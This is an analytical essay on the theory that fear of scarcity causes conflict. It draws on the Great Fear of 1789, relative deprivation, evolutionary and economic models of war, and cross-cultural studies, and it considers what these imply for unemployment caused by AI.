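# Fear of Scarcity as a Cause of Conflict, and What It Implies for the AI Transition

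## What the claim says and how it can be tested

According to the claim that fear of scarcity causes conflict, people who expect to become poorer are more likely to turn on others, even before they have lost anything. Writers have used it to explain revolutions, civil wars and urban riots. Some now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), because machines that could do most human work would give many people reason to expect to become poorer.

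The Great Fear, an episode of the French Revolution, shows what these writers have in mind. Hail and drought had ruined much of the harvest of 1788. Mark's *Great Fear* describes how, by the following summer, unemployed people crowded the countryside and begged from farm to farm, and farmers suspected them of cutting down unripe corn. In late July 1789, rumors spread through the villages that brigands were coming to destroy the crops and that the nobility was plotting to starve the people, though there was no such plot. Villagers armed themselves and guarded roads and bridges. In southern Champagne, some 3,000 men marched out against a herd of cattle they had mistaken for a band of robbers. In several regions, armed peasants invaded manor houses and burned the records of what they owed their lords. The panic had mostly passed by early August, when the National Assembly voted to abolish feudal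 privileges, and fewer than 20 people had died, according to Popular Science's *Rumors spread like viruses. The French Revolution proved it*.

*Evolutionary origin of wars*, by the engineer Keith Henson (2004), states the claim about as strongly as anyone has. Henson wrote that people who do not face "looming privation" do not start wars, though others may attack them, and that a gloomy economic outlook is enough to lead even a people that has been doing well to war. A single war begun by a people with good prospects would refute the first claim. When a correspondent brought up imperialism, in which powerful nations attack weak ones, Henson asked which war was meant and added that instincts formed among hunter-gatherers need not suit the modern world. Gloomy outlooks that led to no fighting would refute the second claim. A more modest claim, that expected loss makes conflict more likely,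 survives both kinds of counterexample, but someone then has to work out how much more likely, and among whom.

### Four kinds of scarcity

Perceived scarcity is the belief that there is not enough of something valued for everyone, whether or not this is true. Writers on conflict often fail to distinguish four circumstances that can produce this belief, all of which French villagers faced in 1789: chronic poverty, sudden loss, having less than expected, and expecting a loss that has not happened.

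Laborers who had little or no land and found paid work only at harvest time were chronically poor. Such poverty changes little from year to year, and people who have never known anything else may come to see it as natural. The failed harvest of 1788, by contrast, was a sudden loss. Bread became so expensive that by 1789 the poorest were spending up to 80 percent of their income on it.

Loss relative to expectation, or relative deprivation, can occur without any fall in income. In *Why Men Rebel Redux*, the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr (2011) repeats the definition from his influential 1970 book, which describes relative deprivation as a gap that people see between their "value expectations" and their "value capabilities". By expectations Gurr means the possessions and way of life that people believe are rightfully theirs, and by capabilities what they think they can get and keep. The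 gap opens when capabilities fall, or when expectations rise and capabilities stay the same. In France, parishes drew up lists of grievances for the Estates-General of 1789, which led many people to expect reform. By July the king had summoned 30,000 soldiers to the Paris region, and reform began to look doubtful.

The rumor of the brigands added anticipated privation, the expectation of a serious fall in one's means of living, though the grain was still standing in the fields. A person can have this fear without any of the other troubles. For example, a well-paid translator who expects software to take over her trade within five years is not poor, has lost nothing, and may even have done better so far than she hoped.

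Fear of scarcity is harder to measure than income. *A Review of Economic Insecurity* (Kolndrekaj, Burdett and colleagues, 2026) in effect treats poverty as a description of the present, income volatility as a description of the past, and insecurity as dread of the future. Researchers can ask people about that dread directly. An American survey in the 1990s asked people for the percent chance that they would lose their job in the next 12 months, and the European Social Survey has asked how likely it is that a household will run short of money for necessities. The answers depend partly on temperament, since an anxious person may name a high figure in a perfectly safe job. Other researchers use records of past losses, on the assumption that people who have lost before expect to lose again. These records are an awkward test of the claim about fear because they don't separate the effect of past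 losses from the effect of dreading new ones.

It is also possible to calculate the loss that workers ought to expect. An index from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, does so with a short formula:

insecurity = U × (1 − I)

Here U is the risk of unemployment, which combines the chance of losing a job with the likely time out of work, and I is the share of lost earnings that benefits replace. If workers can expect to spend 10 percent of their working time unemployed, and benefits cover 60 percent of lost pay, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 percent of earnings. Workers may perceive the danger as far larger or smaller than this.

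### What counts as conflict

"Conflict" is as loose a word as "scarcity". Research on the claim deals with at least six outcomes:

- hostile attitudes toward another group
- votes for extreme parties
- riots
- political violence by individuals, such as an assassination
- civil war
- war between states

Forms of hostility differ greatly in the effort and risk they involve. A hostile answer to a survey question takes a few seconds and carries no risk, while joining a rebellion may be fatal. Collective conflict means hostile action by organized groups, which includes riots and wars but excludes opinions, votes and lone assassins. Radicalization can mean a movement toward extreme political views, or a movement toward supporting or using violence. A person may hold extreme views for life without ever approving of violence.

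Labels have caused trouble in this field before. In 1970 Gurr used "political violence" as shorthand for riots, demonstrations, conspiracies and rebellions, but he later replaced it with "protest and rebellion" because only some of these events had involved violence. Definitions of war also vary. Turchin, in *The War over War, Part II*, counts any lethal violence by one group against another, including the ambush of a lone individual, and accepts that chimpanzees and wolves therefore fight wars. Other researchers reserve the word for conflicts between forces with central leadership and a chain of command. "Scarcity leads to war" could therefore be true of raids between bands of foragers but false of wars between modern armies. The Great Fear was widespread, but it was a wave of riots and raids on property, so it is weak evidence about wars of any kind.

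### The chain from fear to violence

For an expected loss to end in violence, several things have to happen in turn:

1. A shock or a forecast gives people reason to expect less.
2. They feel this as a loss to themselves or their group.
3. They blame another group for it.
4. They organize, or an existing organization takes up their cause.
5. The organized group uses violence.

People can drop out at every step. They may not believe the forecast, or they may blame the weather or themselves. If they do blame others, they may still emigrate, retrain or vote, and many angry organizations hold marches for years without hurting anyone. If, for illustration, each of the four transitions happened half the time, one shock in sixteen would end in violence. A study that proved gloomy forecasts make people feel a loss would establish only one of those four transitions.

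Psychologists, economists and evolutionary theorists explain in different ways why one step should lead to the next, and they disagree about which step decides the outcome. Gurr's model began with discontent, then added people's beliefs about whether political action is justified and useful, and the balance between their capacity to organize and the government's capacity to repress or channel their anger. The sociologist Charles Tilly held that organization is the immediate source of political action, and Gurr, looking back after forty years, agreed that research had mostly confirmed this. Aya (1979) went further and urged scholars to stop guessing about "revolutionary states of mind" and study mobilized groups as they compete for control of the state. On this view, a sudden fear of poverty would explain rather little, because grievances are nearly always present and it is the power to act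 on them that varies.

The steps can also occur in a different order from the one listed. Many French people had believed for decades before 1789 that privileged groups were withholding grain on purpose, so they already had someone to blame when the harvest failed.

A study usually tests only part of the chain. An experiment in which volunteers receive a gloomy forecast and then give their views on immigrants can show that expected loss makes people hostile, but not that it makes them organize or fight. A comparison of the dates of droughts and civil wars covers only the two ends of the chain. Its result may be solid, but it cannot show whether the droughts and wars were connected by fear, hunger, or something else, such as a government running out of tax revenue.

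### What different kinds of study can show

A correlation shows that two things occur together, for instance that countries with more pessimistic citizens have more riots, but not which caused the other. In 1789, smoke from peasants' raids on noble estates convinced villagers farther away that brigands were attacking, so violence caused fear as well as resulting from it. A third factor, such as a corrupt government, may also cause both. A natural experiment avoids much of this problem by using an outside event, such as a drought or a change in world prices, that affects some places but not others for reasons unrelated to their politics. If the places were otherwise alike, any later difference in violence is the effect of the event. But a drought makes people poor as well as afraid, and the comparison alone cannot separate the two. In a randomized experiment, researchers assign a treatment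 by lot, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The treatment can change expectations without changing incomes, as when half the participants read a forecast, but researchers cannot assign countries to civil war by lot.

The most reliable method thus applies mainly to attitudes, which come near the beginning of the chain, and knowledge about wars has to come from events that no researcher controlled. The more useful events are those, such as a false rumor or a reform that a government announces years before it takes effect, in which researchers can study the effect of expecting a loss separately from the effect of the loss itself.

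Historical cases can also mislead because of how scholars choose them. In a 1994 article, the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon reported on a project that looked for links between violence and shortages of resources such as farmland, water, forests and fish. The project chose cases in which a link seemed likely. Such cases can refute the view that scarcity never causes violence and help trace how it might, but they cannot show how often scarcity does not lead to violence. In *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research*, Walker and Smith raise a related worry that relative deprivation is a seductive explanation after the fact. Once a revolt has happened, someone can nearly always find a disappointed hope that came before it.

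Scholars disagree even about the Great Fear, where the rumor was false and the records are unusually full. The social theorist Jon Elster treats it as an outburst of emotion among people ready to believe anything. The historian Georges Lefebvre, whose 1932 book remains the standard work, saw it as a revolt with reasons behind it. Parent and Bastidon, who helped model the rumor's spread from town to town, firmly side with Lefebvre in *Epidémiologie de la Grande Peur* (2025). They point out that attacks on manors clustered where the law required a lord to produce written title to his land, so peasants who burned the papers stood to gain. ZME Science's *The French Revolution spread like a virus and yet was remarkably rational* adds that the model showed no significant link between recent jumps in the price of wheat and a town's joining the revolt.

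This counts against a simple story of hungry people in a panic, but it doesn't rule out fear as a cause, because a reasonable fear can still move people to act. The law of title may explain only what villagers did once they had armed themselves, not why they armed. Parent and Bastidon themselves suggest that the rumor took hold in richer towns because people with more to lose are more afraid of losing it.

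### A shrinking total and a shrinking share

People can end up with less of something even when there is more of it. Homer-Dixon compares scarcity to getting a smaller slice of a pie. This can happen because the pie shrinks, but also because more people divide it or because some people take very large slices and leave little for the rest. Homer-Dixon adds that scarcity is partly subjective, since it depends on what people want and believe as well as on physical limits.

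A plan to relieve scarcity in the Senegal River valley, on the border between Senegal and Mauritania, left some people with less. After drought and the prospect of chronic food shortages, governments in the region planned dams that would expand irrigated farming. Land along the river rose sharply in value before the benefits arrived. The Mauritanian elite, mainly white Moors, then rewrote the law on land ownership and in effect took away the rights of black Africans to farm, herd and fish along the Mauritanian bank. In the spring of 1989, the killing of Senegalese farmers set off ethnic violence in both countries that left several hundred people dead, and Mauritania expelled some 70,000 of its black citizens. A long history of racism also contributed, so the dams were not the only cause. The case suggests that the fear that starts a conflict may be felt by the powerful. Percival and Homer-Dixon,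 in *Environmental Scarcity and Violent Conflict*, describe a general pattern in which powerful groups who anticipate future shortages shift the distribution of resources in their own favor, leaving everyone else with the shortage.

The AI transition is the period in which AI takes over a large share of the work that people now do and the decisions they now make. It could greatly increase total output and still frighten people, because they fear for their share of that output and their place in society. In an economy that produces 100 units, for example, workers might receive 60. If AI doubles output to 200 but the workers' share falls to a quarter, they receive 50 and are poorer, even though the country is twice as rich. If their share falls only to 40 percent, they receive 80, a third more than before, but they have a smaller share of the total and perhaps less say in how the country is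 run. Some writers on AI also worry that governments and owners who no longer needed people's labor would have less reason to look after them. Higher incomes alone would not remove that worry.

The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that greatly expanded resources could make possible outcomes in which almost everyone gains, giving even rivals a reason to cooperate. That prospect would calm people only if they believed some of the gain would reach them. Many workers may also underestimate the trouble ahead. If people whose jobs AI will later take over don't see it coming, they won't have a fear of scarcity to act on, and any conflict will begin only when they lose their jobs.

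## Theories of why expected loss could lead to fighting

Four main theories try to explain why a group that expects to become poorer might fight, even though fighting would destroy lives and property it can hardly spare. Evolutionary theorists attribute it to instincts that formed among hunter-gatherers, and theorists of relative deprivation attribute it to anger over disappointed hopes. Economists compare what people can earn by working with what they could seize by force. Some political scientists blame bargains that fail because one side is about to become weaker. The theories differ on which losses are dangerous, so a forecast of lasting poverty may suggest a risk of conflict under one theory but not under another.

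### Evolution

War is a puzzle for evolutionary theory because a man who fights may die childless, while a man who stays home may share in what the others win. *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1988) sets out the conditions under which natural selection could still favor coalitional aggression, in which several individuals cooperate to attack others of their own species.

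Such cooperation is rare even where it looks profitable. A single male elephant seal can keep a group of females to himself, and the excluded males don't join forces against him, though together they could probably win. In 1988 Tooby and Cosmides knew of only two vertebrate species, humans and common chimpanzees, in which coalitions of more than four fought each other. They think most species lack the mental abilities this takes, because members of a coalition have to notice who hangs back and deny that individual a share of the gains. Otherwise those who hang back leave more offspring than those who fight, and the willingness to fight dies out.

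Where members can prevent cheating, the risk of death may hardly matter. Tooby and Cosmides argue that selection will favor joining an attack, almost regardless of how many attackers die, if four conditions hold:

- The group is sure to win.
- Death strikes members at random, so nobody knows beforehand who will die.
- The survivors divide the gains fairly.
- The survivors take over the mates and other opportunities of the dead, so that none go to waste.

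A former student of theirs illustrates the idea with a lottery in the essay *War. What is it good for?* Two teams of 100 people play for a prize of $1,000, and a coin toss decides which team wins. Before the toss everyone rolls a die, and anyone who rolls a one drops out. The remaining members of the winning team share the prize. A player's expected gain is

p × s × K / (s × T) = p × K / T

where p is the team's chance of winning, s is each player's chance of surviving the die, K is the prize and T is the size of the team. That comes to 0.5 × 1,000 / 100, or $5. The survival chance cancels out, because a deadlier die leaves fewer people to share the prize. Natural selection works on average results over many generations, so it could produce men who are eager to fight even though many of them will die.

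The calculation fits men better than women, since a man could have more children by gaining mates and a woman could not. It also assumes that children can do without fathers killed in war. Tooby and Cosmides reply that hunter-gatherer men often produced little more food than they ate. Their theory therefore fits poorly with the view that scarcity causes war. They write that "war is not simply a response to resource scarcity" and that it may be very advantageous in good times, when a father's work matters least. They propose that people go to war when they are confident of winning, which they judge largely by comparing numbers. If they are right, small minorities are in danger whether or not food is scarce, because attacking them is safe.

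Henson's theory instead centers on bleak prospects. Henson argues that in good times, people do best by raising children and avoiding fights. Eventually the population outgrows its food supply, or the weather turns bad. Xenophobic memes (ideas hostile to outsiders) then spread, and people become less cautious and too sure of winning. Henson adds that even the losers' genes may survive, because the winners of tribal wars usually killed the men but took the young women, who shared many genes with their dead fathers and brothers.

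A small example with invented numbers makes the reasoning clearer. Suppose that a man and his relatives leave 1.0 surviving copies of a gene if they live in peace in a time of plenty, but only 0.4 if they live in peace through a famine. If they attack their neighbors, they have an even chance of winning. Victory secures enough food to bring the figure back to 1.0, and defeat leaves 0.2, through the captured daughters. An attack is therefore worth

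0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

which is better than 0.4 but worse than 1.0. Selection would favor people who attacked in famine and kept the peace in plenty. Henson relies on the second half of this result, in another post from 2004, to explain why humans did not become ever more warlike: people who fight without a worse alternative leave fewer descendants.

With the same numbers, fear could lead a band to fight before anyone goes hungry. If the chance of famine is f, peace is worth 1.0 − 0.6f, which falls below 0.6 when f exceeds two-thirds. A band that waited until it was starving might be too weak to fight, so it could do better by acting on the forecast. Henson speculates that only our branch of the human family could foresee hard times, and that this led our ancestors to kill off rivals such as the Neanderthals.

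But the result depends on the odds and on what victory brings. Suppose the band outnumbers its neighbors so heavily that it wins nine times in ten, and victory brings extra land and mates worth 1.3 copies. In a time of plenty, an attack is then worth 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.19, while peace is worth 1.0. A well-fed band should attack, as Tooby and Cosmides would expect. Henson's rule that only threatened people start wars holds when the odds are about even and victory only restores normal life.

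Henson developed the idea in a 2006 article, "Evolutionary Psychology, Memes and the Origin of War", in *Mankind Quarterly*. Segregationists funded the journal's founding in 1960, critics have long called it a mouthpiece for scientific racism, and few academic anthropologists have been willing to publish in it. The article's argument could still be right, but its publication there is not evidence that specialists found it convincing.

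Wars started by prosperous powers are a problem for the theory. One reply is that people respond to change rather than to absolute levels. Henson's illustration is that warm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and hot to a hand that has been in cold water. A rich country could then go to war because it expected to become less rich. But nearly every government can find some reason for pessimism, so this reply risks making the theory impossible to refute. McDermott (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on the current wars*, presents Russia's attack on Ukraine as a case of a state seizing resources when its own are shrinking, and cites declining national income, but Russia's income was far higher in 2021 than in 2000. McDermott also mentions that Vladimir Putin saw the West as weak and divided, which is the kind of opportunity that Tooby and Cosmides would emphasize. A single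 case cannot show which motive mattered more.

Henson's suggestion that hunter-gatherers periodically had a "requirement to reduce their population" is also weak. Natural selection does not adjust a population to the right size. A man who stayed at home while others died to relieve the pressure on food would leave more children than they did. Tooby and Cosmides point out that biologists have abandoned a similar idea, that animals limit their breeding for the good of the group. Henson's argument does not need this suggestion, because the attackers in the example gain from taking their neighbors' food whether or not the total population falls. But it still has to explain why everyone would take part. Henson's xenophobic memes might make men forget their own safety, but that explanation requires evidence that such men left more descendants than calmer men who shouted the slogans but stayed behind.

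The size of the evolutionary pressure is also uncertain. *What do we know about war as population control* (2019), a blog post, quotes a correspondent who put selection for going to war at close to 40 percent per generation. For selection to be that strong, wars would have to occur in nearly every generation and leave attackers much better off than their peaceful neighbors. Henson (2006), in *Support for an EP model of war*, cited as supporting evidence the Pacific island of Rapa, where people moved to fortified sites some three centuries after settling there. This fits growing scarcity, but we cannot tell from it what the islanders expected or what ideas they were spreading.

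*Evolved Adaptations to War in Humans* (Bartusevičius, Aminihajibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea, that people have mental mechanisms specialized for war, by showing outline figures to about 12,000 Americans. Male figures that faced the same way, like a war party, drew attention about 4 milliseconds faster than male figures that faced in different directions. Female figures produced no clear difference. People also rated larger groups as more dangerous, and the researchers count 11 of their 14 predictions as confirmed. But participants' own strength and the support they could expect from allies did not affect their ratings as predicted, although someone deciding whether to attack would need to weigh both. Nobody in the experiments faced a loss, so a direct test of Henson's account would need a different design. It would give a gloomy forecast to some people at random, measure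 whether hostile ideas spread further among them, and then test whether those ideas made them more likely to fight.

Other scholars doubt that war shaped human instincts at all. *Pinker's List* (Ferguson, 2013) disputes that deadly violence between groups was common enough in prehistory to have done so. Scientific American's *10,000-Year-Old Massacre Does Not Bolster Claim That War Is Innate* dates war to the late Paleolithic era and, following the anthropologist Margaret Mead, calls it a cultural invention. *The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki, 2024) answers that even infrequent war could have shaped humans, just as rare attacks by predators can shape a species. It concludes that small-scale war and cooperation between groups are both older than farming.

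If war is a cultural invention, the same expectation of loss should lead to raids in a society with a tradition of raiding and to something else in a society without one. The evolutionary theorists' position is closer to this than it may appear. In *The evolutionary anthropology of war*, Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham (2020) reject the idea of a single instinct for war. They think that war arises from several tendencies, such as xenophobia and a willingness to sacrifice for one's own group against others, and that these tendencies respond to circumstances. They write that peace becomes possible when groups can gain from each other instead of only at each other's expense. On that view, a shortage could lead to war by turning neighbors into rivals, and a change in trade or politics could make them partners again.

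### Relative deprivation

Relative deprivation theory relies only on the fact that people become angry when they get less than they think they deserve, and doesn't require an ancient instinct for war. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides offer a version of this idea in *Groups in Mind*, where they describe anger as a bargaining tool that people use when others give too little weight to their welfare. Gurr's gap between expectations and capabilities depends partly on what people believe about the future, so a forecast can create this gap while incomes are still rising.

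The political scientist James C. Davies proposed in *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962) that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal. This pattern is known as the J-curve because its graph looks roughly like a J lying on its side. People's expectations keep rising at the old rate after conditions start to worsen, so the gap between what they expect and what they have widens quickly.

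Suppose a worker's income rises from 100 to 110, 120 and then 130 in successive years, and she expects 140 the next year. Instead, a slump cuts her income to 115, which is more than she earned three years earlier but 25 less than she expected. Her neighbor has earned 80 every year and expects 80 again, so his income matches his expectations. According to Davies's theory, she is more likely to rebel than he is, even though she earns much more.

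This prediction distinguishes the theory from any that simply links poverty to revolt. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, quoted by Henson, finds Davies's evidence persuasive and mentions the French, Russian and Egyptian revolutions, the American Civil War and the riots in Black neighborhoods of American cities in the 1960s. In each, well-being grew for a time before a cluster of reversals. Henson thinks the J-curve is what one would expect if people evolved to fight when prospects worsen. But the two theories predict different targets. A band short of food gains by attacking whichever neighbors it can beat, while people who feel cheated should turn on whoever they believe has cheated them, even a strong opponent.

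They also differ over time. People adjust to new circumstances, so a permanent fall in income should be most dangerous in its first years, before expectations decline and the gap closes. The worker in the example might come to expect 115 if her income stayed there for a decade. A temporary fall can be just as dangerous as a permanent one while it lasts, since nobody knows yet that it will be temporary.

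The main objection is that grievances are common and revolts are rare. Most growing economies eventually suffer a recession, so the J-curve describes many countries that never had a revolution. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 years from the histories of various countries, there were 200 sharp reversals after a period of growth and ten revolts. Even if all ten revolts came in a year of reversal, the other 190 reversals would have passed without one. A historian who studied only the ten revolts would find the J-curve every time and might conclude that it predicts revolts very well.

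Scholars also have a lot of freedom in drawing the curve, since they must decide whose fortunes to measure, how long the improvement should last and how steep a fall counts as sharp. The further conditions in Gurr's model, such as the government's strength, help explain why revolt is rare, but the gap itself then explains less.

### Opportunity cost and the size of the prize

Economists who study conflict usually focus on what a person gives up by fighting rather than on anger. The opportunity cost of fighting is the income a fighter could have earned by working instead. When wages fall, this cost falls too, and a rebel leader can recruit more cheaply. Economists also describe a rapacity effect, in which violence rises because the prize to be seized has become more valuable. A sharp rise in oil prices, for instance, may make an oil field worth fighting over even if no one has become poorer.

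These two forces oppose each other when a whole country becomes poorer. Fighters give up less, but they also have less to win, so it isn't clear why poverty should lead to war. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, pointed out that the answer depends on how long the loss lasts. A drought lowers what people can earn this year, but it does not much lower the value of the land, which will produce crops again for whoever holds it next year. In a temporary shock, people therefore give up less by fighting but can still win most of what they could have won before.

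In a simple version of the problem, two groups each earn 10 a year for two years. A group that attacks forfeits this year's income but has a 70 percent chance of winning next year's joint income of 20. If it loses, it gets nothing. Peace is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and attack is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14, so neither group attacks. The choice changes when earnings or the prize change:

| Situation | Own income this year | Own income next year | Prize next year | Value of peace | Value of attack |
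|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| One bad year | 3 | 10 | 20 | 13 | 14 |
| Lasting slump for both groups | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Lasting loss of earnings, prize intact | 3 | 3 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Loss expected next year, prize intact | 10 | 3 | 20 | 13 | 14 |
| Slump expected next year for both groups | 10 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 4.2 |

A single bad year makes attacking just barely worthwhile. A lasting slump that hits both groups makes them far poorer but does not lead to an attack, because little is left worth taking. The incentive to attack is by far the strongest when people's earnings fall permanently but what they could seize keeps its value.

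The last two rows concern people who have lost nothing yet. If they expect their own earnings to fall and the prize to keep its value, attacking now is slightly better than waiting. If they expect everything to shrink, peace is clearly better. On this theory, a forecast that people will earn less is dangerous only if what they could seize is not expected to lose value too. Under relative deprivation theory, a general slump could also be dangerous, because people in it may be just as disappointed as people who are losing out alone.

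Mass unemployment caused by AI would most resemble the fourth row if displaced workers' earnings fell permanently because they did not find other jobs at similar pay, and if AI kept total output at least as high as before. If workers found such jobs after a year or two, the second row would fit better. If AI fell short of investors' expectations and set off a long depression, the third row would fit better, and the theory would give less reason to expect violence.

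The comparison also assumes that people could seize the prize and keep using it. An oil well produces income for anyone who controls it. A data center needs imported chips, a lot of electricity and skilled engineers, and its owners might be able to disable its software from abroad. A crowd that stormed one would probably gain very little. Control of the government would be worth more, because a government can tax AI companies' profits or take over the companies, which suggests that the dangerous contest would be over the state.

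Either of two changes would remove the incentive to fight in the fourth row. If AI gave the police and army better ways to stop an uprising, so that its chance of success dropped below 30 percent, an attack would be worth less than 6, the value of peace. If instead public payments raised the displaced group's income above 7 a year, peace would be worth more than 14, the value of an attack. The first change would still leave the displaced group poor.

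*Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2011) generalizes this argument. In its model, a boom in an industry that employs many workers reduces conflict by raising wages. A boom in an industry that relies mainly on capital adds to conflict because it increases what there is to steal more than it increases wages. AI could have the second effect on a whole economy. Researchers have used swings in world prices to test both effects, mostly in poor countries with farms and mines.

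A serious problem for all these calculations is that a group does not make decisions as a single person would. If a rebellion succeeds in lowering rents or taxing the rich, people who stayed at home benefit as much as those who fought. Each individual therefore does best by letting others take the risks, even when the group as a whole would gain from fighting. A low opportunity cost of fighting makes people easier to recruit, but someone still has to recruit them.

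Tooby and Cosmides suggest that groups might overcome this problem through coercion. People with more to gain, for example because they have many relatives in the group, may find it worthwhile to force the rest to join in. Someone who makes a threat loses nothing as long as nobody resists, so one person with a single bullet can control many unarmed people. Leaders can also get others to do the enforcing, which is why, they write, "sergeants work harder than generals". Displaced office workers scattered across many cities have nobody to enforce participation, at least at first, but soldiers, party militants and members of criminal gangs do. A fall in wages might therefore affect violence mainly by making it easier for such organizations to grow.

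Another difficulty for this explanation is that the two sides could make a deal. In the year of low earnings, attack is worth 14 and peace 13, so a payment of 2 from the other group should prevent an attack. This works if only one group can attack. But if whichever group strikes first has a 70 percent chance of winning, each will want at least 14 to stay peaceful, or 28 between them. They have only 26 to share in such a year, so no division can satisfy both. In a normal year they have 40, and many divisions would work. The advantage of striking first is important in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. It would disappear if each group could be certain that the other would not attack, but neither can make a promise the other has reason to believe.

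### Promises that nobody can enforce

The political scientist James Fearon made such promises central to the study of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) begins from the fact that war is wasteful. The two sides could have agreed beforehand to whatever division the fighting produces and avoided the destruction. A theory of war that assumes sensible leaders must therefore explain why they fail to reach such a bargain. One of Fearon's explanations is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a side that will grow stronger cannot bind itself to keep it.

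Suppose two countries, A and B, have 100 to divide in each of two periods. A war in the first period would cost each side 10 and give the winner the full 200 from both periods. A would have a 0.8 chance of winning that war, but B is growing stronger, and A's chance would be only 0.1 in the second period. A war then would also cost each side 10, but only 100 would be left to win.

A expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 from fighting now. If A waits, B could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting in the second period, so B will not accept less than 80 in any agreement then. That leaves at most 20 for A. Even if B hands over the entire 100 in the first period, A can expect at most 100 + 20 = 120 from peace. A attacks because this is 30 less than it expects from war.

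Both sides would prefer a settlement to war if B could bind itself to give A 55 in the second period. A would then receive 155 in all, which is 5 more than it would expect from war now. B would receive 45, which is 15 more than its expected 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 from war. Any second-period payment between 50 and 70 would suit both. B may be sincere in offering one, but A knows that by then B will be strong enough to break its word, and no court can make it pay.

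This is the logic of preventive war, a war started now for fear of being weaker later. On this logic, the side that expects to decline will attack while it is still strong. Once it has declined, most of the reason for war is gone, because the two sides can strike a bargain that reflects the new balance of power. Fearon would therefore expect the most trouble just before the reversal, whereas Davies would expect it just after.

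The decline has to be both large and fast. In the example, if A expected its chance of winning to fall only from 0.8 to 0.4, B would later be willing to give A as much as 50, and A could do as well from peace as from war. Many states have declined gradually without attacking anyone. The theory also depends on a loss of power, not of income. A country that expected to become poorer at the same rate as its rival would expect no change in its chance of winning, so it would have no reason to attack early.

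Within countries, the threatened side might be workers whose labor is still essential. They can win concessions today by threatening to strike, but they might lose that power once machines could do their jobs. The owners of the machines could promise generous future payments, but workers might doubt that the payments would continue once strikes no longer hurt the owners. On this theory, workers would have an incentive to press their demands early, while their labor was still needed. Striking or voting is much less risky than an uprising, so the theory explains why a conflict might start early better than why it might turn violent. Workers would also have a reason to prefer guarantees that are hard to revoke, such as ownership of shares, to a benefit that parliament votes on every year.

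Critics have questioned whether people weigh war in this way. McDermott objects to Fearon's assumption that states generally avoid risk. Psychology experiments show that a person who is cautious about gains may still take risks to avoid losses. Someone who sees a settlement as a certain loss may therefore gamble on a war with a worse average outcome, and even an enforceable promise might not prevent it. Some people also refuse to trade away land or beliefs they hold sacred, whatever they are offered. And in the example, A knows its future strength exactly, while real leaders have to rely on forecasts and may start a war to prevent a decline that would never have come.

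The table below sets the predictions side by side. Evolution has two rows because Henson and Tooby and Cosmides expect different things.

| Theory | Loss expected but not yet felt | Temporary loss | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution: Henson | Hostile ideas spread, and attack becomes likelier | Danger while prospects look bleak | Danger until prospects improve or people get used to the loss |
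| Evolution: Tooby and Cosmides | Little effect unless victory looks likely | Same | Same |
| Relative deprivation | Anger if people expect less than they feel is theirs | Greatest danger after years of improvement | Danger fades as expectations fall |
| Opportunity cost and rapacity | Attack likelier only if the prize will keep its value | Attack likelier | Attack likelier only if the prize keeps its value |
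| Commitment problem | Attack likelier if a large, rapid loss of power is coming | A rival may attack while the other side is weak | Little danger once the balance has settled |

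## Evidence from small-scale and prehistoric societies

Small-scale societies are useful for studying whether hunger, fear or opportunity leads people to fight. When a harvest failed in a village with no government, nobody sent grain from elsewhere, and the people who feared hunger could decide for themselves whether to attack their neighbors. The evidence comes from ethnographers, who observed such societies and interviewed their members, and from injuries on old skeletons.

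### War and unpredictable disasters

The best-known study based on ethnographers' descriptions is *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (1992), by the anthropologists Carol and Melvin Ember. They began with a standard sample of 186 mostly preindustrial societies from around the world and asked what predicted how often each went to war. They defined war as combat between territorial groups, which included fights between villages. Two coders independently read the ethnographers' accounts and rated the frequency of war on a five-point scale, from absent or rare to almost constant. The Embers used only ratings on which the coders agreed or nearly agreed. They generally left out societies that a colonial power had pacified, because outside force had stopped those wars regardless of local conditions.

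The Embers could not simply compare peaceful societies with warlike ones, because too few were peaceful. Their later review, *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004), reports that fewer than 10 percent of the unpacified societies had little or no war, and more than 70 percent fought every year.

The coders also rated three kinds of resource problem over a 25-year period: the threat of famine; the threat of droughts, floods or pests that destroy food; and chronic shortage, such as a yearly hungry season. Any threat of disaster at all went with frequent war, but war did not increase steadily with the number of disasters, so the Embers divided the societies into those with no threat and those with some. In societies without a state, the threat of disaster had a correlation of 0.71 with the frequency of war, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

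The Embers then tested the threat of disaster against a rival explanation, socialization for mistrust, which includes warning children about witches and telling them not to visit neighbors. In a regression, which estimates the effect of each condition while holding the other constant, mistrust mattered about half as much as the threat of disaster (standardized coefficients of 0.30 and 0.59). Together they accounted for half of the variation in war frequency in the whole sample, and two-thirds in societies without a state. Chronic shortage was not a significant predictor, and 21 measures of harsh child-rearing had no significant link with war.

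War may cause mistrust as well as result from it. The Embers concluded that war leads parents to raise aggressive sons, rather than that raising aggressive sons leads to war, partly because pacified societies put less effort into making boys aggressive. Parents who expect a raid have as much reason to warn their children about the neighbors.

Neighboring societies often share ancestors, customs and weather, so they are not fully independent cases. A single long feud can also raise the scores of both sides. This is less of a problem in a worldwide sample, where most societies live far apart, than in a regional one, but there are still probably fewer independent cases than societies.

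### Why the Embers blamed fear

The Embers inferred fear from the pattern of their results, since nobody had asked the members of these societies what they feared. Chronic shortage did not predict war, so hunger alone was apparently not enough to cause it. Societies that lived under a threat of disaster but had none during the 25 years fought very often, as did societies that had suffered at least one. Victors almost always took land or other resources, even when they were not short of anything at the time. The Embers concluded that people went to war to protect themselves against disasters they expected but could not predict or prevent. A yearly hungry season, by contrast, is usually less deadly, and people can prepare for it.

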